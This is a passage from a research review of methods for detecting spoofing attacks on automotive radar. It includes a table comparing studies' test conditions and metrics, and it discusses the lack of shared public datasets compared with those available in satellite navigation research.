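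| Sun and colleagues, randomised transmission | None reported | Signals without the random choice | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Toker and Alsweiss, reversed sweeps | Several recordings | Second radar's signal, added by computer | Attacks just below the threshold | Decides every frame | None in 1,000 frames of one recording |
| Higgins and colleagues, neighbouring sensors | Simulation only | Readings of 0.1 m or 100 m | None reported | Decides at every reading | About 5% of runs |
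| Stelzer and colleagues, train radar | 10 new routes | Disturbances based on natural effects | No attackers | Decides every frame | AUROC |
| Griebel and colleagues, ghosts | Same drive, two other radars | No attacks | No attackers | 23 ms of computing | F1 score |
| Chamseddine and colleagues, ghosts | Drives left out of training | No attacks | No attackers | Uses one frame | F1 score |
| Kraus and colleagues, ghosts | New scenarios, parked car | No attacks | No attackers | Uses 0.3 s of data | F1 score and average precision |

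None of these tests measured false alarms per hour of driving. The studies that best separate training places from test places include no attacks, and those that include attacks have little or no ordinary driving. Combining the best figure from each column would be wrong because the figures describe different detectors.

Tests on real car-radar hardware have become more common. Qian and Pathak (2025), in *Toward Spoofing-Resilient and Communication-Integrated MmWave Radar Sensing*, designed a chirp configuration and signal processing that make modulated signals look different from natural echoes. In field tests with 77 GHz sensors, their system, SCR, reliably detected fake objects, whether the spoofed value was distance or speed. The prototype in *AttackDeceiver* also used commercial radar kits. Such tests show that a method can work outside simulation, but they don't replace hundreds of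 hours in traffic.

### Public recordings

None of the public datasets described here contains recordings of spoofed automotive radar signals. Kraus and colleagues have released their labelled ghosts, and nuScenes contains ordinary driving data. The University of Birmingham's *COSMOS Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) Dataset* (2022) covers interference, with recordings made over five days in November 2021. The public repository holds only representative examples because the full collection exceeds 2 TB. Le and Le's benchmark includes attacks, but these are simulated changes to data from a drone-surveillance radar.

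Satellite navigation researchers have more shared data for testing spoofing detectors than automotive radar researchers do. Besides TEXBAT, they can use a repository from the Finnish Geospatial Research Institute (FGI), which holds raw recordings of GPS and Galileo signals with three types of spoofing. Different teams can run their detectors on the same recordings and compare results directly.

Nothing similar exists for car radar, so each team has to make its own attacks, usually with its own radar and in a few places. If a team combined ordinary data from a public collection with attacked data from a laboratory, the two sets would differ in hardware, surroundings and processing, and a detector could score well by recognising the laboratory rather than the attack. A useful public dataset would need recordings with and without attacks from the same radars on the same roads, with some of the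 places and attacks held back for testing.
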